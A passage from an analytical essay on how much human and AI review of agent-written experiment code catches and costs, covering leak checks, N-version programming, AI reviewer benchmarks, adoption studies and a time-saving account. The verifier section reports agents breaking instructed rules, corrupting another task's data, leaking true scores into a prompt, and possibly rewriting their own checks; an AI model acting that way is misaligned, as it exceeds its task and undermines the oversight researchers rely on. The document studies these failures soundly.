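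The program with the leak rewords each question five times before it splits the data. All five copies carry the same false label, and 99.8 percent of the copies in the test set have at least one other copy of the same question in the training data. Suppose the model has memorised the false labels and correctly matches 60 percent of the test copies to them. If it guesses the rest with a 25 percent chance of being right, it scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70 percent, on random labels.

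The check works only if she shuffles all the labels before the rewording. If she shuffled after it, each copy would get its own random label, so memorising one copy would not help with another, and the program would score 25 percent despite the leak. If she shuffled only the training labels, she might get a false alarm, because a language model can already give many of the true answers before fine-tuning.

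Changing the file itself also exposes the program that falls back on made-up data, because that program never reads the file and so its scores don't change. If she had shuffled the labels inside the program, after the loading step, she would have shuffled the made-up labels too, and the scores would have dropped as expected.

The check does not detect skipped replies or unfair tuning, since both methods still fall to 25 percent. Reporting the best of 20 runs can raise the score by up to about four points, which is easy to mistake for chance. Luo and colleagues used a related method, secretly flipping some of the test labels to look for leaks.

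The table applies all these checks, and the independent rewrite described next, to the five invented errors.

| Check | Leak through rewording | Skipped replies | Made-up data | Untuned baseline | Best of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a known score | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Same method on both sides | No | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Published baseline | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually | Yes | No |
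| New seeds | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Shuffled labels in the file | Yes | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Independent rewrite | Unless repeated | Unless repeated | Unless repeated | Unless repeated | Unless repeated |

These entries are inferences from how the checks work. Nobody seems to have measured how often such checks expose errors in experiments that agents wrote, so their catch rate is unknown.

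### Writing the experiment twice

The researcher could ask a colleague or a second agent to write the experiment again from the same request, without seeing the first program. The two programs should have exactly the same number of test questions and compute exactly the same accuracy from the same saved replies. She should check these numbers as well as which method wins, because with only two methods, two faulty programs can easily produce the same winner.

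Software engineers have tried *N-version programming* for programs that must not fail. Several people write the same program separately, in the hope that they won't make the same mistakes. If two versions each failed on one input in a thousand, and their failures were unrelated, they would fail together on one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how 27 programmers from two universities each wrote a program to the same specification without communicating. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Later work by the same team traced most of the shared failures to a few types of fault, and other researchers pointed to gaps and ambiguities in specifications as an important cause. Writing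 a second version independently is still worthwhile, since Hatton later showed that several versions can be more reliable than one even when their failures are related.

The chance that two versions of a program share an error follows the same formula as the chance that two readers miss the same defect. It is the square of the error's average probability plus the variance of that probability between tasks. Suppose an agent makes a certain error in 20 percent of programs. If the error is equally likely in every task, two versions share it 4 percent of the time. But if the wording of the request always triggers the error in one task out of five and never in the others, two versions share it 20 percent of the time, and their agreement is no evidence that the error is absent.

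Two runs of the same model probably share more errors than two people do, because people differ in training and experience, while the runs differ only in chance and in what happens along the way. Two models from different companies probably fall somewhere in between. This is an inference, and most studies of AI-written code can't test it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that these studies measure correctness, diversity and quality, none of which shows whether two versions fail together.

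If a vague request causes the shared error, changing the model may not help. The researcher could instead explain to her colleague what she wants to find out and have him write a new request in his own words. She can then start reading where the programs from the two requests disagree.

### Scripts that check the research process

Some checks can run automatically after every step. *Glite ARF* (Philippov, Katunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary Python scripts, called verifiers, block an agent's work until it meets fixed rules. For example, an agent may not change files outside its own task folder, and every command must have a log. The team had first put such rules in the agents' instructions, but agents still broke them in a low single-digit percentage of cases, which adds up over hundreds of tasks.

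The rules came from real accidents. One agent was supposed to add 2,244 rows of test data but also recomputed old data, corrupting 20,304 training rows. A verifier now rejects any change that touches another task's folder. The scripts took about 1 percent of the running time in a later project.

The team used the system to enter a competition on predicting how difficult English words are for learners. At one point its typical prediction error dropped to 0.609, which a person found implausibly good. Four sets of input data contained information derived from the difficulty scores the model was supposed to predict. In one case, an agent had put the true score into a prompt under the name "actual difficulty". Without those four sets, the error rose to 0.802.

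No verifier had flagged a problem, because the files were in the right format and place, and verifiers don't check whether an analysis is valid. The scripts did help with the repair. Every score had a record of the code that produced it, so the team found the cause within minutes. Philippov and colleagues built the system they describe and have not yet measured what share of errors it catches, but they plan to do so by planting past incidents in test projects. They also warn that an agent could rewrite the verifiers, so the scripts protect against carelessness but not deliberate evasion.

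### Missing seeds and logs

Repeating an AI system's experiment requires more than the code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 24 research systems had published.

| Published | Systems out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How the reported result was selected | 16 (67%) |
| Seeds or execution logs | 9 (38%) |

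Someone who gets a different number without having the seeds can't tell whether the cause is an error or chance. Nobody can count the runs that the system left out if there are no logs. The survey did not test whether the published code still runs, so the share of repeatable experiments may be lower than 38 percent. One person classified the systems, and a second person checked ten of them from the abstracts and agreed on 90 percent of the labels for published material.

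The researcher is in a better position than someone reading about these systems, because before the agent starts, she can require it to save seeds and logs.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

In 2024, OpenAI reported an early test of AI reviewers, using models called CriticGPT that it had trained to point out problems in code written by a language model. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critique to a human one in 63 percent of cases. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Paid reviewers who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

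*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested newer models on a much larger set of 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change became part of the program, and people found the other half only afterwards. The AI reviewers got no hint that a bug was present. The table shows how often one of their five highest-ranked comments identified the bug.

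| Model | Bugs caught earlier by reviewers | Bugs people found only afterwards | Average number of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 3.1 |

Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9 percent of all the bugs, compared with 47.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. It caught 64.2 percent of the bugs that people found only afterwards, which is the more relevant figure for the researcher because she wants help with what she misses. But people did eventually find all of those bugs, while a silent error in an experiment may never be noticed.

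Most of the study's researchers work at Microsoft, which sells the review tool they used to run the models. This could bias comparisons between tools, but gives them little reason to favour a model from Anthropic.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) at Nutanix, a software company, report much lower catch rates in *CR-Bench-v2*. They tested nine review systems on 174 changes with one known bug each. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. One of them, which used GPT-5 mini to criticise and revise its own review, found 33.7 percent, almost the same as the model's 33.4 percent on later-found bugs in the Microsoft study. The setups differed, so the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the newer models explain much of the gap between the two studies' best results.

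Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1 percent of the bugs, although 78 percent of its comments were useful. The share of comments that are useful is a poor measure of how many bugs a reviewer catches, whether the reviewer is an AI or a human.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers raise the same issues as human reviewers. The AI systems found about 40 percent of the issues that people had raised. Those issues include comments on style and design, so the figure is not a catch rate for bugs, but it does show that human and AI reviewers often notice different things.

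### Bugs that AI reviewers miss

The catch rate is likely to be lower on the agent's program than on these benchmarks. The median change in the Microsoft study had 189 lines, and bugs in larger changes were less likely to be detected. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the changed lines as for bugs that required knowledge of other code or a test run. Detection dropped by up to 25.5 percent on 800 changes from two of Microsoft's own products, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines.

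The six strongest AI reviewers opened the file with the bug in 96 percent of reviews and commented on that file in 80 percent, but correctly identified the bug in only 56 percent. Running the code made up only about 8 percent of their steps, so the checks described above can add something these reviewers mostly leave out.

In some cases, the models relied on the author's description of the code. One change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, contained a faulty condition. A code comment and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do, and every model accepted it as correct. A misnamed function in an agent's experiment code, like the `split_by_question` example, could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way. The researcher could ask the reviewer to check the code against her original request.

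An AI reviewer adds less to her own reading the more its misses overlap with hers. Suppose the code starts with an average of two result-changing defects, and she catches half of such defects while the AI reviewer catches 64 percent. If their misses are unrelated, adding the AI reviewer raises the chance that no such defect remains from 37 to 70 percent. With the earlier half-and-half mixture of easy and hard defects, if the AI reviewer catches 98 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones, the chance rises only to 53 percent.

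The Microsoft study reports that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1 percent of the bugs, but it did not test them together. It calculated the figure by adding the half of the bugs that people originally caught to the 64.2 percent of the other half that the AI reviewer caught. The figure therefore can't be used to predict how many bugs a person will find after reading an AI's comments.

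### False alarms

False alarms matter as well as catch rates, because a reviewer that objects to everything would catch every error. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models often judged correct code to be wrong when they compared it with a description of what it should do. More elaborate prompts could make this worse, and some of the models' explanations were persuasive but did not reflect the code.

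The closest figures for experiment code come from Luo and colleagues, whose AI auditor looked for test data that had leaked into training. When given only the paper, the auditor flagged 47 percent of the projects with a leak and 56 percent of those without one. When given the code and logs, it flagged 83 percent of the projects with a leak and 22 percent of those without one.

If 100 out of 1,000 experiments contain a leak, the auditor, at the second pair of rates, flags 83 of them and 198 of the 900 sound experiments, so only 30 percent of its warnings are correct. An experiment that it doesn't flag has a 2.4 percent chance of containing a leak, down from 10 percent. Both results are useful if the researcher treats a warning as a reason to check the experiment, not as proof of a leak. Real leaks may be harder to spot than these planted ones.

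In a study of warnings from conventional bug-finding tools, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), an explanation from a language model cut the average time to check a warning from about 10 minutes to about 3. A wrong but persuasive explanation could also save time, by convincing the reviewer too quickly.

An AI reviewer that is allowed to repair the code may also break something that worked. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) therefore judges reviewers by whether the final program is more correct than the first draft, and counts repairs and new errors separately. For the same reason, the researcher can repeat her checks after every repair.

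### What happened when projects adopted AI review

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million reviewed changes in 207 open-source projects. They distinguished simple language-model reviewers, which comment on a change, from agents, which can also look up other code and run tools. For each project, they compared the period before it used either kind of reviewer with the periods after it adopted them.

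| How the project adopted AI review | Share of projects | Days to a decision per 1,000 changed lines, before AI | Change after agents joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Few simple reviewers, then agents quickly | 32% | 10.4 | −4.5 |
| Simple reviewers quickly, then agents | 22% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |

Decisions became faster in the first two groups, but review quality did not consistently improve. Zhong and colleagues measured quality by warning signs in the review process, such as an empty description, a change of more than 500 lines, or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes. At least one sign appeared in 69 to 76 percent of changes that only people reviewed, and in 78 to 94 percent of those that involved AI.

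Most of this difference comes from the sign that a project relies on one reviewer. A project that sends every change to the same AI account will show this sign almost automatically, whether or not the account misses bugs. The study didn't count defects, so it doesn't show whether AI review made the code better or worse.

It does suggest how people behave when an agent reviews first. In many of these reviews, the agent summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." Faster approval may therefore mean that people read less. It may also do little to relieve reviewers, since Newman and colleagues found that using AI review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up.

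### Whether agents should replace human readers

Monperrus argues that agents should take over most code review. He says they can find defects, enforce standards and explain code to a team at a lower cost than human review, which takes 10 to 15 percent of developers' working hours at large organisations. He thinks requiring people to review AI-written code won't work, because they can't keep pace with the agents and so approve what looks right. The code then seems to have been checked, but the project doesn't get the benefit of a real check. He recommends that independent agents do the checking and call in a person when they are uncertain or the risk is high.

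Much of the evidence in the earlier sections supports him. Readers missed many faults even in short programs, and many researchers don't mention reading AI-written code at all. The best AI reviewer found most of the bugs that people had discovered only after a change was merged, and it cost about $3 per review. Someone who has to choose between a hurried human reading and a good AI review may well be better off with the AI review.

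However, his paper doesn't present a new study, and some of its evidence is weaker than he suggests. It cites the Microsoft finding that few review comments concern bugs as a sign that people miss deep errors, but that finding doesn't measure what share of bugs reviewers catch. It also relies on how many reported software problems agents can fix, but an agent fixing a reported bug already knows that something is wrong, while a reviewer has to discover it.

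Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the same mistakes it tends to make, and suggests using several agents built on different models. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* gives some reason to doubt that this is enough. GPT-5.6 Sol alone found 49 percent of the bugs that were discovered later. Three independent reviewers with that catch rate would together find 87 percent. When another agent combined three reviews by the same model into one list, the five highest-ranked comments covered 53.6 percent of those bugs. With three different models, they covered 52.8 percent. The combining step may have dropped some correct findings, but mixing models had no visible advantage over using the same one three times.

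There is least evidence about errors of meaning, where the code does what its author intended but the experiment doesn't answer the question. The graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues objected mainly to errors of this kind, and a person had to recognise the leak in the word-difficulty project. AI reviewers can raise such problems, as the agent did when it questioned a reprogrammed baseline in its own review. But the benchmarks contain software bugs that someone could confirm and fix, so they don't measure how reliably AI reviewers raise errors of meaning.

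The opposing view is that people should still review code after an AI has reviewed it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes that an agent first look for simple errors and broken rules, that the author fix them, and that a person then review the change rigorously. The Microsoft study recommends skipping human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences, and Pereira and colleagues advise against letting agents approve changes on their own.

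This view depends on people finding serious errors that the AI missed, and the evidence for that is also incomplete. In the controlled study of expert developers, AI-written reviews led them to find more minor issues but no more serious ones. The researcher might avoid some of this effect by finishing her own list of defects before she reads the AI's comments, although nobody seems to have tested that order.

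She also has a reason to read the code that most software teams don't have. They may be satisfied if a program works, but she has to explain what her number measures and defend her conclusion. Monperrus replies that agents can write explanations on demand. She would still have to check those explanations against the code, at least for the lines that choose the data and compute the score.

His proposal makes an exception for cases like hers, keeping human oversight where correctness depends on requirements that no agent has received. If she gave the agent a two-sentence request, many of the requirements for a fair comparison exist only in her head, so neither the agent that wrote the code nor the agent that reviews it can check them all.

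## What review costs and how much of the gain from automation it takes

The reading, the extra checks and a colleague's second opinion all take up time that the agent was supposed to save. To see how much of the saving is left, the researcher can keep an account in hours of human work:

time saved = W − (I + R + F)

Here W is the time she would need to write the program by hand, I is the time she spends instructing the agent, R is the time people spend reading its code, and F is the time spent on rework after somebody finds a defect. The agent's own working time doesn't count, because she can do something else while it runs. She also has to weigh the time saved against the expected loss from missed defects, which is the chance that a wrong conclusion survives the review multiplied by the hours it would waste.

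### The account for 1,200 lines

Suppose the program would take her 16 hours to write by hand, but with the agent she spends one hour on instructions and two on rework. If nobody read the code, she would spend three hours and save 13. The table shows how much of those 13 hours reading the code would take. The faster rate is the lower end of the Cisco advice, and the slower one is what Fagan allowed in meetings.

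| Who reads | Hours of reading | Total hours | Speed compared with writing by hand | Share of the 13 hours used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 300 lines an hour | 4 | 7 | 2.3 times as fast | 31% |
| One person, 150 lines an hour | 8 | 11 | 1.5 times as fast | 62% |
| Two people, 300 lines an hour each | 8 | 11 | 1.5 times as fast | 62% |
| Two people, 150 lines an hour each | 16 | 19 | Slower | 123% |

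She would have done better to write the program herself than to use two slow readers. One slow reader takes eight hours, as do two fast readers combined, and none of the experiments described so far compared the two options. Two fast readers are probably the better choice if they know different things.

The table's figures are based on two hours of rework always producing a usable program. Sometimes the whole design is wrong, as the graders judged it to be in both of the agents' papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. If a share *q* of the agent's programs are useless after review and she writes those by hand, the average time with one fast reader is 7 + 16*q* hours, or 11 hours if one program in four is useless. Automation stops saving time once more than 56 percent of the programs are useless, or more than 31 percent with one slow reader.

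People who work with agents sometimes compare the time it takes to read the code with the time the agent took to write it instead. In an interview study, *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), one participant said that manual review typically takes "three to four times as long" as the AI's work. That ratio may well be right, but it doesn't show whether the agent saved time. If the agent wrote the 1,200 lines in one hour and the researcher read them in four, review would take four times as long as writing, and she would still save nine of her 16 hours.

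### What writing by hand would really have cost

The comparison of 16 hours with 7 assumes that nobody would have reviewed the hand-written program. If a colleague would have spent four hours reviewing it, the comparison is 20 hours with 7, and the agent makes her 2.9 times as fast. The agent still saves her the full 13 hours, because she would have needed the review anyway. Even the longest review in the table, by two slow readers, no longer cancels the gain, because the hand-written program would take 32 hours and the agent's 19.

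The fair baseline depends on how many defects she leaves in her own code. Suppose her program would contain one result-changing defect on average, and the agent's would contain two. If a reviewer catches half of the agent's defects, one remains, so her unreviewed program and the agent's reviewed one are equally trustworthy, and it is fair to compare 16 hours with 7. If her code is no better than the agent's, her unreviewed program is less trustworthy than the agent's reviewed one, and the fair comparison is 20 hours with 7. No study has counted such defects in both kinds of experiment code, so she can't be sure which case applies.

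The account leaves out that writing the program by hand teaches her what every part of it does, which she would otherwise have to learn by reading. That knowledge is more useful if she plans to build on the program than if she will run it once.

### The limit when only reading remains

Better agents may need fewer instructions and less rework. Even if they needed neither, the researcher would still have to read the code, so the maximum speedup over writing by hand is W ÷ R. With one fast reader, that is 16 ÷ 4, or four times as fast. With one slow reader it is twice as fast, and with two slow readers there is no gain.

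The limit is her reading speed divided by her writing speed, so it doesn't depend on the program's length. She reads 300 lines an hour and writes 75 (1,200 lines in sixteen hours), which gives a limit of four. But this holds only if the agent's program is as long as the one she would have written. If the agent uses 2,400 lines for the same job, one fast reader needs eight hours to review them, and the limit falls to two.

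Computer scientists know the general form as Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the original work stays as slow as before, and the rest becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

The overall speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ *f*, however large *s* becomes. In the baseline, review takes 4 of the 20 hours, so *f* is 0.2 and the limit is a fivefold speed-up. Automation currently cuts the other 16 hours to three, which makes *s* about 5.3 and the overall speed-up 2.9, as before.

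The same law applies to the project that the program is part of. If designing the study, waiting for runs, interpreting the results and writing them up take another 64 hours, the whole project takes 80 hours by hand. Saving nine of those hours makes the project only 1.13 times as fast.

To get past the limit, people have to read faster, read less, or leave some of the reading to a machine. Companies that adopted coding agents have already had to choose among these.

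### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes merged per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* examines what happened, using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

The number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools with the output of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI use at the April 2026 level raised output to 1.46 times what it had been, a smaller increase than the overall rise. Two stricter methods estimated that adoption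 raised output by only 14 and 18 percent on average, and neither result was significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers think those methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. It is fairly clear that AI raised output, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, because the company also had more developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to about 21 percent. The share that received automated review grew from about 19 to about 84 percent.

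These shares understate the growth in unreviewed code, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes in the earlier period, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but doubled the number approved without a comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but reviewers handling so many more changes are unlikely to have read them all as closely as before.

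When people reviewed changes labelled as AI-written, those changes took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging, and drew about 9 percent more comments, than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Slower review therefore offset some of the benefit of the company's extra output, and the company avoided much of the remaining review work by letting people review a smaller share of the code.

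The investigators found no evidence that this caused a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier change, a rough sign of problems, stayed flat. But the investigators say that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, so they can't rule out that quality suffered. A flat rate of reversals also wouldn't be evidence that an experiment is free of silent errors.

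The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools and had many new code repositories, so the researchers consider its gains an upper bound for the industry. The gain was 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 and 12 percent in older ones, though the latter was not statistically significant. A newly written experiment is probably more like the newer repositories.

The tools cost little compared with people's time. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per change.

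### Hundreds of companies

One company with a public target may be unusual, but *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, uses records from several hundred software firms. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, and Chen and Stratton used those differences in timing to compare firms before and after adoption.

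The paper has been revised as new data arrived. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* and TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* summarise the version circulating in October. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) describes the 14 November revision.

| | October version | November revision |
|---|---|---|
| Work events recorded | 300 million, to March 2026 | 445 million, to August 2026 |
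| Firms | More than 700 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Changes submitted | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Delay after submission | +49% until merging (from 7.0 to 10.5 days) | +56.1% until approval |
| Comments per change | +35% | +38.6% |

Both versions cover more than 700,000 people. The revision changes the most quoted result, which was that agents produce more code but no more finished software. In the revision, finished tasks seem to rise a little, though still much less than the amount of code. The revision also strengthens the evidence that review is causing delays. It finds that changes wait 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer and that the review itself takes 58.5 percent longer.

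The revision also estimates that coding labour fell by 22.7 percent and review labour rose by 43.4 percent, which allows a rough calculation of how much of the time saved on coding goes to extra review. If both figures refer to hours, a firm that used to spend four hours on coding for every hour of review would, for every 20 hours of the two combined, save 3.6 hours of coding and add 1.7 hours of review, nearly half of the saving. At a firm that used to spend two hours on coding for every hour of review, the extra review would take almost all of the saving. The firms also produced more code with this labour, so the calculation understates what they gained.

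Slow review may not be the only reason finished work rose so little. When Jellyfish presented an earlier version of the paper, it suggested that firms may be using AI on minor maintenance, or that gathering requirements and coordinating teams delay the work more than writing code does. Bigger tasks do not seem to be a reason, since according to UA.News the October version found no change in the tasks' size or complexity.

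These results seem to conflict with those from the company that doubled its output, where reviewers commented on a shrinking share of changes. Woodruff had argued that most overloaded teams approve code without really reading it. He withdrew the claim after reading the revision, because these firms' reviews had become slower and drew more comments, while bug reports per developer showed no significant change. The difference may be because the single company had a public target for merged changes, which gave everyone a reason to approve them quickly. Woodruff adds that firms that pay to track their engineering may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor substitute for data on failures in use.

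Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4 percent. The exact numbers from a simulation like this deserve little weight, but output levels off in the first case for the same reason that the researcher's speed-up can't exceed W ÷ R.

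### From lines of code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure how much of a gain in coding remains at each later stage of production. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Published figures for this study differ, and those given here come from the version of 27 May 2026.

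Developers who adopted interactive agents, which edit code while the developer works alongside, wrote 741 percent more lines of code and submitted 65 percent more changes for review, but released only 20 percent more software. With all kinds of tool combined, commits (saved sets of edits) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the team did not calculate an effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software.

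From this pattern, Demirer and colleagues estimated an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, with zero meaning that it cannot replace any. At 0.25, if human effort became 1 percent more expensive relative to AI output, a firm minimizing its costs would reduce its ratio of human effort to AI output by only about 0.25 percent.

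A simplified version of their model shows what such a low value implies. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on it afterwards, set both to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration. Finished output is then

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. If the amount of code grows without limit, output rises by only 26 percent, because output then depends almost entirely on human effort, H. The actual model has several such stages in a row. A blog post of the same name, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), points out that the paper's reasoning can be translated into Amdahl's law.

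The 0.25 reflects more than review, because people also have to test the software, polish it and decide that it is worth publishing before they release it. The data cover mainly public projects and leave out software that companies use internally, and the team could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) mentions a study by researchers at the same two universities, MIT and Pennsylvania, that covered more than 500,000 GitHub developers and had a similar conclusion. This may be a later version of the same work.

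### Why she should time herself

The researcher can fill in her own account only if she knows how long things took, and people can misjudge this badly. In 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks with or without AI. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

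The slowdown is probably out of date, since the trial used tools from early 2025. O'Reilly reports that METR has since concluded that AI tools have become more useful, but can no longer measure by how much. The developers who like AI most now refuse to work without it, even for an experiment, so METR thinks its later figures probably understate the benefit. The slowdown may also have depended on the setting. Other trials found that developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster with AI, and the company that doubled its output gained least in its older code, which is more like the mature projects in METR's trial.

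The developers' mistaken impressions are a reason to be cautious about self-reported gains. According to O'Reilly, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in late 2025, and they reported being 50 percent more productive with AI. These engineers work for the company that makes the tool, and such an estimate doesn't show how often they had to step in to rescue a task. The researcher should therefore record the hours she spends on instructing, reading and rework for a few programs, and how often she had to help the agent, before she decides how much the agent saves her.

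She should also measure how long she spends using an AI reviewer. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of review than those who didn't (a correlation of 0.16). This may be because people with too much to review have more reason to try it.

### Which of these costs apply to research

Much of the review delay in companies comes from waiting for somebody else. A researcher who reads her own agent's code can start at once, so she avoids the extra days before approval unless she asks a colleague to review it. If she will run the experiment only once, she can also ignore maintainability defects, which reduces both R and F.

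In other respects, review is a heavier burden in research. In the November revision of Chen and Stratton's paper, people who knew the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews, whereas the researcher is seeing the code she reviews for the first time. She also has no users to report the faults she misses, so reading less carefully saves hours but raises the expected loss later.

Barnes, an astronomer, writes in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) that an agent can produce thousands of lines of working code in minutes, but that checking them can take days or weeks because a person has to be convinced the code is accurate and sustainable. This is the closest account from a scientist, though it is his experience rather than a measurement, and he is presenting a software package meant to speed up the checking. His estimate is consistent with the reading rates. At 300 lines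 an hour and four hours of reading a day, 6,000 lines take five days. Part of the time Barnes describes would go on making sure the code is sustainable, which matters less for a program that will run once.

Barnes also points out that an agent may change code that a person has already checked. In his example, a script in step 2 of a project produces data for step 8, and the agent later changes that script without telling the researcher, so the result of step 8 is out of date. She then has to review the code again or rely on a check that no longer applies. If the agent rewrites a third of her 1,200 lines three times, rereading the new lines at 300 an hour adds four hours and brings the total from 7 to 11. She can reduce this time by asking for all the changes at once, and by comparing the new version with the one she read so that she doesn't have to start from the beginning.

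If she runs a program only once, she also has fewer chances to make up the time spent instructing the agent and learning how the code works. A company can spread that time over years of use. If she expects to run ten similar experiments, she might have the agent write one shared program for loading the data and computing the scores, and spend eight hours reading it. That comes to less than an hour per experiment, plus whatever time she needs for the parts that differ. But one missed error in the shared program would affect all ten results.

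### When to stop reading

The researcher should keep reading as long as another hour of it is expected to save more than an hour of wasted work. To apply this rule, she needs to estimate how many hours a wrong conclusion would waste and how much each hour of reading improves her chance of a correct one.

Suppose the program starts with an average of two result-changing defects, and the reviewer begins by tracing the reported number back through the code, so that her first hour covers the lines that matter most. The catch rates in the table below are assumptions, and are probably too high for silent errors. They rise more slowly as the review goes on because the remaining defects are harder to catch. The chance that no result-changing defect remains is e^(−2(1 − p)), where p is the catch rate.

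She is considering two experiments. One is a pilot run that she will use only to decide what to try next. If its result is wrong, she will waste about 16 hours on follow-up work before she notices. The other supports the main claim of a paper. If its result is wrong, she and the people who build on it will waste about 400 hours.

| Total reading | Catch rate | Chance that no defect remains | Hours of loss prevented per extra hour of reading, pilot run | The same, headline claim |
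|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30% | 25% | 1.8 | 45 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 37% | 0.6 | 16 |
| 8 hours | 60% | 45% | 0.3 | 8 |
| 16 hours | 65% | 50% | 0.1 | 2 |

The first hour of review raises the chance that no defect remains from 14 to 25 percent. For the pilot run, that prevents an expected loss of 1.8 hours, so it is worth doing. Each of the next three hours would prevent an expected loss of only about 0.6 hours, so she should stop after the first. Including one hour of instructions and two of rework, the pilot run takes four hours of her time, a quarter of what she would need to write the code by hand. Under these assumptions, though, its result is still more likely wrong than right, so she should not quote it later as if she had checked it properly.

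For the headline claim, each of the last eight hours of review in the table still prevents about two hours of loss. She should do all 16 hours, although the total of 19 is more than writing the program by hand would have taken. A claim worth 400 hours would justify a long review of her own code as well, so the higher total isn't a reason to write the program by hand.

With these catch rates, the first hour of review saves more time than it takes if a wrong result would waste more than about 9 hours. The next three hours are worthwhile if it would waste more than 25 hours, the four after that if it would waste more than 49, and the last eight if it would waste more than about 170. Most of the uncertainty is about the size of the loss, which she is likely to underestimate if she counts only her own time. When the Scripps group published its inverted protein structures, much of the harm fell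 on scientists elsewhere who couldn't publish results that contradicted those structures.

Time spent reading could also go to other checks. After 16 hours of reading, the headline claim still has a 50 percent chance of containing a result-changing defect, so the expected loss is about 200 hours. If an hour spent shuffling the labels or running new seeds lowered that chance by even two percentage points, it would prevent eight hours of expected loss, four times as much as one of the last hours of reading. She should therefore run such checks well before she has read for 16 hours.
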